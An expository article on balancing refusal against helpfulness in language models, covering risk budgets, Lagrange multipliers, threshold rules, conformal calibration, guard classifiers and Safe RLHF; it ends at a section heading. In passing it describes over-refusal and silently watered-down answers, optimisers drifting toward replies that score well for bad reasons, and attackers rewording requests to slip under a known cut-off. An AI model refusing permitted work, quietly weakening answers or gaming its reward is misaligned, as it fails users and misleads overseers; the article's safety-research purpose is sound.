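# Optimisation and game theory for balancing refusal against helpfulness in language models

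## Answering, refusing and the scores that decide between them

A language model that receives a risky request can refuse, answer in full, or give something in between. The companies that deploy these models want replies to be both useful and safe, but for a small but important share of requests, no reply is fully both. Researchers have approached this problem with optimisation, which maximises helpfulness under a limit on risk, and with game theory, which treats the exchange as a contest with a user or attacker whose intentions are hidden. Some of the resulting methods are elaborate. A simpler alternative is to discard every reply whose risk score is above a fixed value and send the most helpful of the rest.

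### Choosing a reply without knowing the user

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic imagines 1,000 users who all ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are curious or want to avoid an accident, but a few may mean harm. The model cannot tell them apart, so its decision applies to all of them, and Anthropic describes such decisions as more like policies than individual choices.

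Suppose a share $q$ of the senders is malicious, and that an answer brings a benefit $b$ to each honest sender and does harm $H$ through each malicious one. If refusing has a value of zero, answering is better when $(1-q)\,b > q\,H$. With one malicious sender in 1,000, that holds as long as the harm is less than 999 times the benefit. A warning about cleaning products easily meets this condition, but help with a biological weapon does not. Anthropic accepts that the model should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others, and that it can help where the possible harm is slight, even if most of the people asking have bad motives.

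Nobody knows $q$, $b$ or $H$ for a real prompt, and the prompt's wording is a poor guide to them. OpenAI trained its o3 model to decide whether to answer or refuse each request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two requests for the same technical data on setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering calculation, and refused when the request opened by asking how to light the charge from a distance.

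Some responses fall between those two. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues trained the model to choose among a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out the operational detail, and a refusal that points to a safer alternative. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, instead distinguish general discussion of the risky topic from concrete help with a safer version of the task. They found that the general discussion was unsafe surprisingly often, and the concrete help much less often. A vague reply can therefore be unsafe, so a system cannot judge a reply's risk by its level of detail.

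Over-refusal means refusing a request that was safe to answer, or needlessly weakening the answer. Anthropic's list of such faults includes citing unlikely harms, assuming bad intent without cause, and giving a watered-down answer without telling the user. Counting refusals can miss this last fault, because a reply can fail the user badly and still look like an answer.

### Two scores for every reply

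*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) compares three replies to the question of how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. The first names two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. The second says only that home chemistry is dangerous. The third suggests baking soda and vinegar, and a supervised laboratory for anything stronger. A single overall score could easily give the first two the same result, since the first is informative but dangerous and the second is harmless but useless. The usual practice is therefore to score each reply separately for helpfulness and risk.

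Helpfulness normally comes from a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the more helpful one. Engineers then fit the network so that the probability of a person preferring reply $y$ to reply $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88 per cent. Only differences count: adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt would change nothing. So a reward score of 3.1 means very little until one knows what the alternatives scored.

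Risk scores come from several sources, including cost models and guard models. A cost model also learns from comparisons, but people judge which reply is more harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a label marking each reply as harmful or harmless, so that a cost of zero separates the two. A guard model is a classifier that gives the probability that a prompt or reply is unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023) is an early example with openly available weights. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) updates the probability at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the reply grows, and a separate rule turns these probabilities into a verdict.

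Many guard models don't make that separation and label text only as safe or unsafe. *ProbGuard* (2026) argues that safety judgements are inherently uncertain, especially near the start of a reply, and replaces the label with an estimated probability that the rest of the text will turn out unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) makes a smaller change, adding a middle label of "controversial". Two-way labels are a particular problem for the methods discussed here, because an optimiser given only the label "safe" cannot distinguish a reply with a 5 per cent chance of doing harm from one with a 45 per cent chance.

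Nguyen and Tran-Thanh score replies without a second model. They ask the language model itself whether a reply answers the question well and whether it is potentially harmful, and compute each score from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

These scores come in different units, even when they are all called "risk". A limit of 0.10 means a one-in-ten chance of harm only if the score is a calibrated probability, so that about one in ten of the replies that score 0.10 are unsafe. On a cost model's scale, 0.10 means something else. The scores are also all estimates. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, use separate symbols for true helpfulness and safety and for the learned scores, because a deployed system has access only to the learned scores.

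### History of the separate scores

The separation of helpfulness from harmlessness goes back to work at Anthropic in 2021 and 2022. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and acknowledged that these aims conflict when someone wants help with a harmful act. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then collected two separate datasets. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful in conversations where they were trying to provoke the model. Reward models trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, so the team trained on a mix of both, which still produced a single score. *Constitutional AI* (2022)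 also describes collecting the two kinds of data separately. In 2023, Dai and colleagues took the further step of training a reward model and a cost model side by side and keeping both scores.

### Changing the model or choosing among its replies

A developer can use the scores in training or in selection. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make good replies more likely. Selection happens at inference time, while the model is answering a request. The model writes several replies with its weights unchanged, and the scores determine which one it returns.

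The standard way to select a reply is best-of-N, which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) sets out in three lines: sample N replies, score each with a reward model, and return the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that practitioners use it widely, but also that there is a standing worry that the top-scoring reply may be the one the reward model most overrates. Plain best-of-N does not account for risk. Doing so requires a second score, and most selection methods differ in how they add it.

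Training is expensive, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, point out that a developer may have to repeat it for each application, each population of users and each change in the safety requirements. It also requires access to the weights, which the small firms Nguyen and Tran-Thanh have in mind lack because they rent a model through an online interface. Selection instead adds computation to every request, since the system generates N replies and sends one. It is also limited to the replies the model wrote, so it cannot find a safe one if all N are dangerous.

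For that case the system needs a fallback reply, a fixed safe reply, usually a refusal, that it returns when no other candidate is acceptable. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh put the fallback among the candidates and measure everything else from it. If a reply has helpfulness $h$ and risk $s$, and the fallback has $h_0$ and $s_0$, the reply's helpfulness gain and extra risk are

$$M = h - h_0, \qquad \Delta = s - s_0.$$

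The fallback then scores zero on both scales by convention, which does not mean that refusing has no downside. Anthropic tells Claude never to see an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, and Yuan and colleagues give a refusal credit for helpfulness when it includes an explanation and offers alternatives. Using such a refusal as the fallback raises $h_0$, so every other reply shows a smaller gain over it.

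### One problem, a price and a game

Most of the methods are attempts at the same problem. Let $\pi$ be a probability distribution over replies $y$, and choose it so as to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[M(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\Delta(y)] \le T.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over replies drawn from $\pi$, and $T$ is the risk budget. The method maximises expected helpfulness while keeping expected risk at or below $T$.

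The meaning of $\pi$ depends on the method. In training, $\pi$ is the model itself, because a language model is a probability distribution over texts, and the averages usually run over many prompts as well as many replies. In selection, $\pi$ can be a mixture, which assigns weights adding up to one to a handful of candidate replies. The system then draws the reply it sends according to those weights. Picking one reply outright is the special case where one candidate has all the weight. Spreading the weight gives the optimiser more room, since a risky reply can have a small weight while safer ones keep the average risk down, but the user receives only one reply, which may be the risky one.

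Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving $\pi$ far from the reference model, the model the developer started with. Without this penalty, an optimiser tends to drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons. Some approaches do not fit the formula. Yuan and colleagues set no budget and train on the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe reply scores zero however useful it is.

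A Lagrange multiplier replaces the fixed limit $T$ on average risk with a penalty. The method subtracts $\lambda$ units of helpfulness for each unit of risk and maximises $M - \lambda\Delta$. If $\lambda$ is 2, a reply with an extra risk of 0.3 loses 0.6 from its helpfulness. When $\lambda$ is zero, the method ignores risk; as $\lambda$ rises, riskier replies score lower relative to safer ones. The right $\lambda$ is the value at which average risk just meets the limit, or zero if the most helpful choice was already within it. Chittepu and colleagues borrow a term from economics and call $\lambda$ a "shadow price for harmfulness", since it is also the rate at which helpfulness would increase if the limit were raised slightly.

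In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in poker. Each player assumes the opponent will play well, and so looks for the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad. That strategy often involves choosing moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a player who always picks rock, but not one who picks each move at random with equal probability. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and a mixture over replies is the same mathematical object.

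The price and the game turn out to be closely related. Imagine that one player picks $\pi$ and wants the payoff below to be large, while an opponent picks the price $\lambda$ and wants it to be small:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[M(y)] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\Delta(y)] - T\right).$$

If the first player goes over the budget, the bracket is positive and the opponent can make the payoff arbitrarily low by raising the price. If the first player stays under it, the opponent can do no better than a price of zero. The first player therefore keeps to the budget and collects as much helpfulness as it allows, which is the original constrained problem. *Games and Duality*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, develops this link between games and constrained problems for convex problems in general. The link explains why game terms appear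 in papers that solve constrained problems. The opponent in this formula only sets a price and does not represent a malicious user, so training against a real attacker is a different method.

### Four replies and a budget

Suppose a system has four candidate replies to one borderline request. The figures are hypothetical, and both columns are measured relative to the refusal, which is the fallback.

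| Reply | Helpfulness gain | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious answer | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Full answer with safeguards | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Unrestricted answer | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The risk budget is 0.10. Which reply should the system return?

Wachi and colleagues analyse a threshold rule, under which the system discards every reply whose risk score exceeds a fixed value and returns the most helpful one left. Dai and colleagues instead train the model to respect the limit, so that it seldom writes dangerous candidates at all. Chittepu and colleagues leave the model frozen, estimate a single multiplier from a small set of prompts, and penalise every later reply by its risk times that multiplier. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train a defending model together with an attacking model, so that the defender faces a live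 opponent. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh solve a linear program for each prompt and draw the reply from the resulting mixture. A linear program maximises a linear quantity under linear limits, which standard solvers can do exactly and quickly. Researchers also disagree about whether the limit $T$ should apply to the average risk, the risk in the worst few per cent of cases, or the risk of every single reply.

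## The case for a threshold on risk

In the four-reply example, a threshold rule with its cut-off at the risk budget of 0.10 returns the cautious answer, because both of the more helpful replies exceed the cut-off. The cautious answer has an extra risk of 0.05, which leaves half of the budget unused. The linear program is meant to use the remaining half.

The rule makes one comparison per candidate and then takes a maximum. It needs no extra training or solver, and it has no randomness, so the same candidates always produce the same reply. An auditor investigating a complaint can look up the reply's risk score and that day's cut-off to see why the user got a refusal. The rule also has a theoretical advantage, because when a system can only answer or refuse, the best possible rule is itself a kind of threshold.

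### The best rule for answering or refusing

Suppose the system has one possible answer to each prompt $x$, and can either send it or refuse. The answer has a helpfulness gain $M(x)$ and an extra risk $\Delta(x)$ over the refusal, and the budget $T$ limits the average risk over all prompts. If $a(x)$ is the probability that the system answers, its problem is

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[a(x)M(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[a(x)\Delta(x)] \le T.$$

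Charging the multiplier $\lambda$ for each unit of risk changes the objective to $\mathbb{E}[a(x)(M(x)-\lambda\Delta(x))]$. Each prompt now contributes a separate term, so the system can decide prompt by prompt. It should answer when the inner bracket is positive and refuse when it is negative. For answers that carry some extra risk, this means

$$a^*(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M(x)/\Delta(x) > \lambda,\\ \tau & \text{if } M(x)/\Delta(x) = \lambda,\\ 0 & \text{if } M(x)/\Delta(x) < \lambda.\end{cases}$$

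The rule is a threshold on the ratio of helpfulness to risk. The probability $\tau$ matters only for prompts whose ratio equals the threshold. Answering all of these prompts might push average risk above the budget $T$, and refusing all of them might leave some of the budget unused, so the system answers a random share of them that brings average risk to $T$.

A short argument proves that no other rule within the budget does better. Take any rival rule $a$. At every prompt, $(a^*-a)(M-\lambda\Delta)\ge 0$, because $a^*$ is 1 wherever the second bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Averaging over prompts and rearranging gives

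$$\mathbb{E}[a^*M]-\mathbb{E}[aM]\ \ge\ \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[a^*\Delta]-\mathbb{E}[a\Delta]\right)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The last step holds because $a^*$ spends the whole budget and the rival can spend no more. (If answering every useful prompt stays within the budget, $\lambda$ is zero and there is nothing to ration.)

This result parallels the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, which concerns a test that must choose between two hypotheses while keeping its false-alarm rate below a fixed level. The test that detects the most true cases raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant. This ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here risk corresponds to false alarms and helpfulness to detections, and the same inequality proves both results.

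### When a cut-off on risk alone is enough

The optimal rule divides helpfulness by risk, whereas a threshold rule's filter uses only risk, and the difference can matter. Suppose four kinds of request are equally common and have these hypothetical scores, and the average risk may not exceed 0.06.

| Request | Helpfulness gain | Extra risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 3 |
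| C | 0.9 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |

The ratio rule answers A and C every time and B one time in five, for an average helpfulness of 0.465. A cut-off on risk answers the least risky requests first, so it answers A and B every time and C three times in five, for an average of 0.435. Its average is lower because B is fairly safe but of little use, and answering it every time leaves too little of the budget to always answer C.

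If every answer were equally helpful, the two rules would agree, because the ratio of helpfulness to risk would depend only on the risk. They also agree whenever the ratio falls steadily as risk rises, as it does in the model of honest and malicious senders. The ratio in that model is $(1-q)b/(qH)$, which falls as the malicious share $q$ rises. If the benefit $b$ and the harm $H$ are fixed, the system only has to estimate $q$. But $b$ and $H$ differ between a question about cleaning products and one about a biological weapon, which is a good reason to use a separate cut-off for each subject.

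A cut-off on risk is also optimal if the limit applies to each reply individually. The allowed replies are then those under the cut-off, and the most helpful of them is by definition the best choice, however many candidates there are.

A similar rule appeared much earlier in work on classifiers that may abstain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) starts from C. K. Chow's 1970 model, in which a wrong label incurs a loss and abstaining incurs a fixed penalty. The best policy is to choose the label with the lowest expected loss, and to abstain if even that loss exceeds the penalty. If a refusal counts as an abstention, the penalty is the harm that refusing does to the user. The greater that harm, the more risk the system should accept before refusing.

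Franc and colleagues proved that a cut-off on expected loss is optimal for two related problems. In the first, a designer wants to accept as many cases as possible while keeping the average loss on accepted cases below a target. In the second, the designer wants the lowest average loss while accepting at least a given share of cases. The same form of rule solves both because both count every accepted case equally. The system again chooses at random only at the boundary, and when the losses vary continuously, ties have probability zero, so it never needs to randomise.

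The analysis also has two useful consequences for anyone setting a cut-off on a guard model. The score only has to rank cases correctly by expected loss, so it doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. When the target is an average risk, the right cut-off is at or above the target, because the many low-risk cases offset the few near the cut-off. An engineer who wants an average risk of 0.10 and discards everything above 0.10 is stricter than necessary.

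### Choosing the cut-off from data

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a cut-off from a sample of labelled examples, with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample and for any score, good or bad. Let $\theta$ measure how strict the system is, and let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$ at that strictness, somewhere between 0 and a maximum $B$. The loss must never rise as $\theta$ rises. Given $n$ calibration examples with average loss $\hat R_n(\theta)$ and a limit $\alpha$, the method picks the least strict setting that passes a slightly pessimistic test:

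$$\hat\theta=\inf\left\{\theta:\ \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\theta)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\}.$$

The expected loss on the next example is then at most $\alpha$.

The term $B/(n+1)$ accounts for the worst possible loss on the next example. If we knew that example's loss at every setting, we could choose the least strict setting at which the average loss over all $n+1$ examples is at most $\alpha$. Each of the $n+1$ examples is equally likely to be the new one, so the new example's expected loss at that setting would also be at most $\alpha$. The real method assumes the worst possible loss instead, so it always chooses a setting at least as strict, and extra strictness cannot increase the loss.

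With 500 examples, a limit of 0.10 and a loss of 1 for each harmful reply, the calibration set may contain at most 49 harmful replies. A limit of 0.001 requires at least 999 examples, even if none of the replies is harmful, so the method needs a large calibration set for the rare and severe harms that worry developers most.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem with an expectation over both the new example and the random draw of the calibration set, so the guarantee is an average. Some kinds of prompt can fare much worse than others, and an unlucky calibration set can produce a cut-off that is too lenient. The theorem also requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails if the users change after calibration, or if someone learns the cut-off and rewrites a request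 to get under it.

The requirement that loss never rises with strictness is just as important. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without it the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum $B$. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the requirement makes the chosen setting stable when one example is added, and that the guarantee follows from this stability.

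A system that only answers or refuses meets the condition if refusals count as harmless, because a stricter cut-off can only turn answers into refusals. A system that picks the most helpful of several candidates may violate it, because a stricter cut-off can remove a harmless reply and lead the system to select a harmful one with a lower risk score. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses the same problem in systems whose adjustable setting governs which actions they take. One remedy is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but can make the chosen setting very conservative.

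### Conformal Arbitrage

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses this calibration to divide the choice of reply between a Primary model and a Guardian, which can be another model, a fixed rule or a person. The Primary model scores every candidate reply for helpfulness, and the system keeps those within $\theta$ of the top score. If only one is left, the system sends it without consulting the Guardian. Otherwise the Guardian picks the one it scores as safest.

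In the four-reply example, the helpfulness scores are 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. At $\theta=0.2$, only the unrestricted answer survives, so the user receives it. The Guardian can choose the full answer with safeguards at $\theta=0.35$, the cautious answer at $\theta=0.7$, and the refusal at $\theta=1$. The cut-off therefore applies to the score gap (the Primary's lead in helpfulness), not to a risk score. If the lead is large enough, the most dangerous reply goes straight to the user. The guarantee permits this because it covers only the average.

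Calibration measures how much safety the system gives up by restricting the Guardian's choice. If $g$ is the Guardian's score, $A_i$ all the candidates for prompt $x_i$ and $C_\theta$ the ones the system keeps, the loss is

$$L_i(\theta)=\max_{y\in A_i} g(x_i,y)-\max_{y\in C_\theta(x_i)} g(x_i,y).$$

A larger $\theta$ keeps more candidates, so the loss cannot increase and conformal risk control applies. The system uses the smallest $\theta$ that satisfies the calibration inequality with $B=1$.

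Overman and Bayati also prove that their router is close to optimal among score-gap routers, which use the Primary when its lead is at least some threshold and the Guardian otherwise. No score-gap router that meets the risk budget has an expected helpfulness more than a term of order $1/n$ above theirs. The theorem assumes that examples are independent, that risk falls continuously and strictly as the threshold rises, and that helpfulness changes smoothly and never increases with the threshold.

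This result is narrow. The rules it compares differ only in one number, and both risk and helpfulness fall as that number grows, so the best choice is the smallest value that meets the risk budget. The theorem shows that a finite sample is enough to approximate that value. It gives no reason to think that the score gap is the right quantity to threshold, and the argument for two actions supports using a ratio that includes risk instead.

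The safety experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 90,000 prompts, each with two replies. Annotators marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and graded the severity of any violation in each reply from 0 (no violation) to 3. Overman and Bayati kept the 3,552 prompts where the replies differed in severity and the more helpful reply was not the safer one. GPT-4.1, instructed to ignore safety, was the Primary. The Guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label. They ran 30 trials, each with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for evaluation.

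| Policy | Picked the more helpful reply | Average excess severity | Prompts sent to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| Budget 0.60 | 47.5% | 0.571 | 19.0% |
| Budget 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| Budget 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

Conformal Arbitrage kept average severity within budget at all six levels tested. At equal severity, it picked the more helpful reply 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points more often than a router that called the Guardian at random. The only other comparison was with each model alone, and the paper reports none with a plain threshold on risk, a fixed penalty or any other optimiser.

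The experiment is a better test of the guarantee than of the gain in helpfulness. The Primary picked the more helpful of two replies 51.9 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance on these prompts. The Guardian read the human severity labels directly, which no deployed system can do. Its 15.6 per cent is also odd, since on prompts filtered this way the safer reply should never be the more helpful one. Presumably the safety and severity labels disagree on some prompts. The method has so far been used only to choose among fixed options, and Overman and Bayati say that free-text replies would need specially designed losses.

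### Filtering token by token

A threshold can also act while the model is still writing. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define the value $V_t$ as the probability that the finished reply will be safe, given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens, if the base model carries on as usual. Their method allows only tokens that keep this value at or above a cut-off $c$. If $\pi$ is the base model's distribution over the next token, the filtered distribution is

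$$\pi_c(y_t)=\frac{\pi(y_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{V_t\ge c\}}{Z_c},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and $Z_c$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Of all the distributions that exclude tokens below the cut-off, this one is closest to the base model in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Competing methods tilt the probability of every token towards safety, so they alter replies that needed no change.

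An intervention is unnecessary when the base model would have finished the reply safely. With exact values, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe replies the filter disturbs is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability of a safe reply to prompt $x$ and the average runs over safe replies. The proof follows the odds of harm, $(1-V_t)/V_t$, as the reply grows. Among replies that end safely, these odds behave like a gambler's fortune in a fair game: at each step, their expected next value equals the present one. A fortune that cannot go below zero has at most a one-in-$k$ chance of ever growing $k$-fold. The odds start at $(1-p)/p$ and the filter acts only if they rise above $(1-c)/c$, which gives the bound. If the base model is safe 90 per cent of the time on every prompt, a cut-off of 0.5 disturbs at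 most 11 per cent of safe replies and a cut-off of 0.2 at most 3 per cent.

In practice a small neural network estimates the value from the model's internal activations, and its errors invalidate the proof. The team therefore sets $c$ by conformal risk control. They take a set of safe replies, record the lowest estimated value each one reached, and choose the highest cut-off that would have disturbed at most about a share $\alpha$ of them. The limit on disturbing safe replies holds even when the estimator is bad, but the cut-off may then be so low that it stops little harm.

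Conformal Arbitrage and value-filtered decoding use the same tool to limit opposite errors. Overman and Bayati cap the loss of safety and accept whatever helpfulness is left, while Einbinder and colleagues cap needless interference and accept whatever harm is left. A single cut-off can fix one of these error rates, and the quality of the score then determines the other.

The experiments covered three small open models and three datasets, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Value filtering kept replies much closer to the base model's than three competing methods did. It balanced safety and helpfulness as well as the competitors or better on two datasets, but no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. In one comparison, it raised the share of harmless replies from 84 to 93.5 per cent on HH-RLHF, from 76 to 93.5 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86 to 92.5 per cent on BeaverTails. Controlled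 decoding, a competing method, reached 90.5, 79.5 and 88.5 per cent respectively.

Those gains came at loose settings, which allowed the filter to intervene in up to 45, 85 and 65 per cent of safe replies respectively. An intervention may change only the wording, so these figures are not rates of over-refusal, but they do allow frequent intervention. The same Llama model also produced the safety labels that trained the value estimator, which probably makes the results look better than they are. The paper includes three cases in which the base model's reply was safe and the filtered one was not.

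### Thresholds in training and deployment

Meta used a cut-off inside the reward when it trained the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). The training had two reward models, one for helpfulness ($R_h$) and one for safety ($R_s$, where higher means safer), and combined them piecewise:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s<0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On a prompt without a tag, a reply with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.20 gets a reward of 0.9. If its safety score drops to 0.10, the reward is 0.10, regardless of its helpfulness. Meta then rescaled these scores and subtracted the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. This design needs no multiplier to trade one score against the other. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the replies under the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55 per cent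 of the unsafe replies. The tags helped to cover the rest, because they marked prompts likely to provoke unsafe replies, and on those prompts Meta always used the safety score.

The best published figures on a threshold in use come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that screen traffic mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype refused too many harmless requests, and that an updated version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The accompanying paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), bases the cost estimate on 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens.

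The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses two cut-offs. A linear probe, a classifier that needs very little computation and reads activations the model has already computed, scores every exchange. Exchanges above the first cut-off go to a larger classifier, and the system refuses if a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds the second. A false alarm from the probe only adds some computation, so the first cut-off can be low. In earlier tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the refusal cut-offs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how much protection it gave. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, which fixes the limit on false alarms first.

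The team ran the finished system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05 per cent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1 per cent on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. *Exstill* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also described screening systems.

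Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, comparing the new system's rate of 0.05 per cent with the original 0.38. In Cunningham and colleagues' own paper, their version of the older system refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic, so the new one cut refusals by only about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038 and 0.036 per cent, but needed many times more computation. The new system's clearest improvement is therefore that it needs less computation.

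A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is one request in 2,000. It includes every refusal by the classifier, so the rate of mistaken refusals can't be higher. But it is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Chemists and biologists probably see a higher rate, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

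## The case for training under a safety constraint

In the four-reply example, the threshold rule could return the cautious answer only because the model had written one. Anthropic's classifiers can block a dangerous reply but can't turn it into a safe one. Training can teach a model that used to give the unrestricted answer to give the full answer with safeguards. A trained model also needs only one reply per request, and it keeps its training when someone runs it without the developer's filters.

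Most work on this approach builds on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Safe RLHF adds a second score and a limit on it.

### Safe RLHF

Crowdworkers first marked each reply as safe or unsafe. A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to financial crime. The workers then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asked for advice on becoming a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer could rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. Asking separate questions produced more consistent judgements. Workers agreed with one another 69 per cent of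 the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, but only 62 per cent when asked for a single overall preference.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Let $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, let $y^+$ be the more harmful reply in a pair and $y^-$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a reply labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. The cost model $c$ minimises

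$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y^+)-c(y^-)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s^+c(y^+)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s^-c(y^-)\big).$$

The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful reply above that of the other. The remaining terms push the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below zero.

Dai and colleagues began with the requirement that every reply to every prompt have a cost of no more than zero. They judged this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost to $T$ instead. This is the general constrained problem again, with helpfulness as the reward $r$, risk as the cost $c$ and the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The model trains on $r-\lambda c$ while a second rule adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$.

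### Why the multiplier rises

After each training step $k$, Safe RLHF compares the limit with $\bar c_k$, a running average of the cost of recent replies, and sets

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k-T),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. When the average cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the multiplier rises. When the average is under the limit, the multiplier falls, and the logarithm keeps it from ever reaching zero. The second round of training used $\alpha=0.04$ and $T=-3$. With those settings and a multiplier of 1, an average cost of 2 is 5 above the limit and raises the multiplier to 1.22. An average cost of $-8$ lowers it to 0.82.

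A higher multiplier makes the model safer because of the form of the best policy at a given price. If $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, that policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and shrinks with its cost.

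Take the four-reply example again, with its budget of 0.10. Suppose the reference model writes each of the four replies equally often, and let $\beta$ be 0.2. The formula then gives these results:

| Multiplier | Refusals | Unrestricted answers | Average extra risk | Average helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 3% | 25% | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.10 | 0.52 |
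| 5 | 26% | under 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Training that starts with a multiplier of 1 exceeds the budget, so the update rule raises the multiplier to about 2.5. A multiplier of 5 would also meet the budget, but it would cause many unnecessary refusals, and the update rule would lower it. At about 2.5, average helpfulness is 0.52, higher than the 0.4 that the threshold rule got from the cautious answer. The model still gives the unrestricted answer about once in 120 replies, because the budget applies only to the average.

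### Three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model

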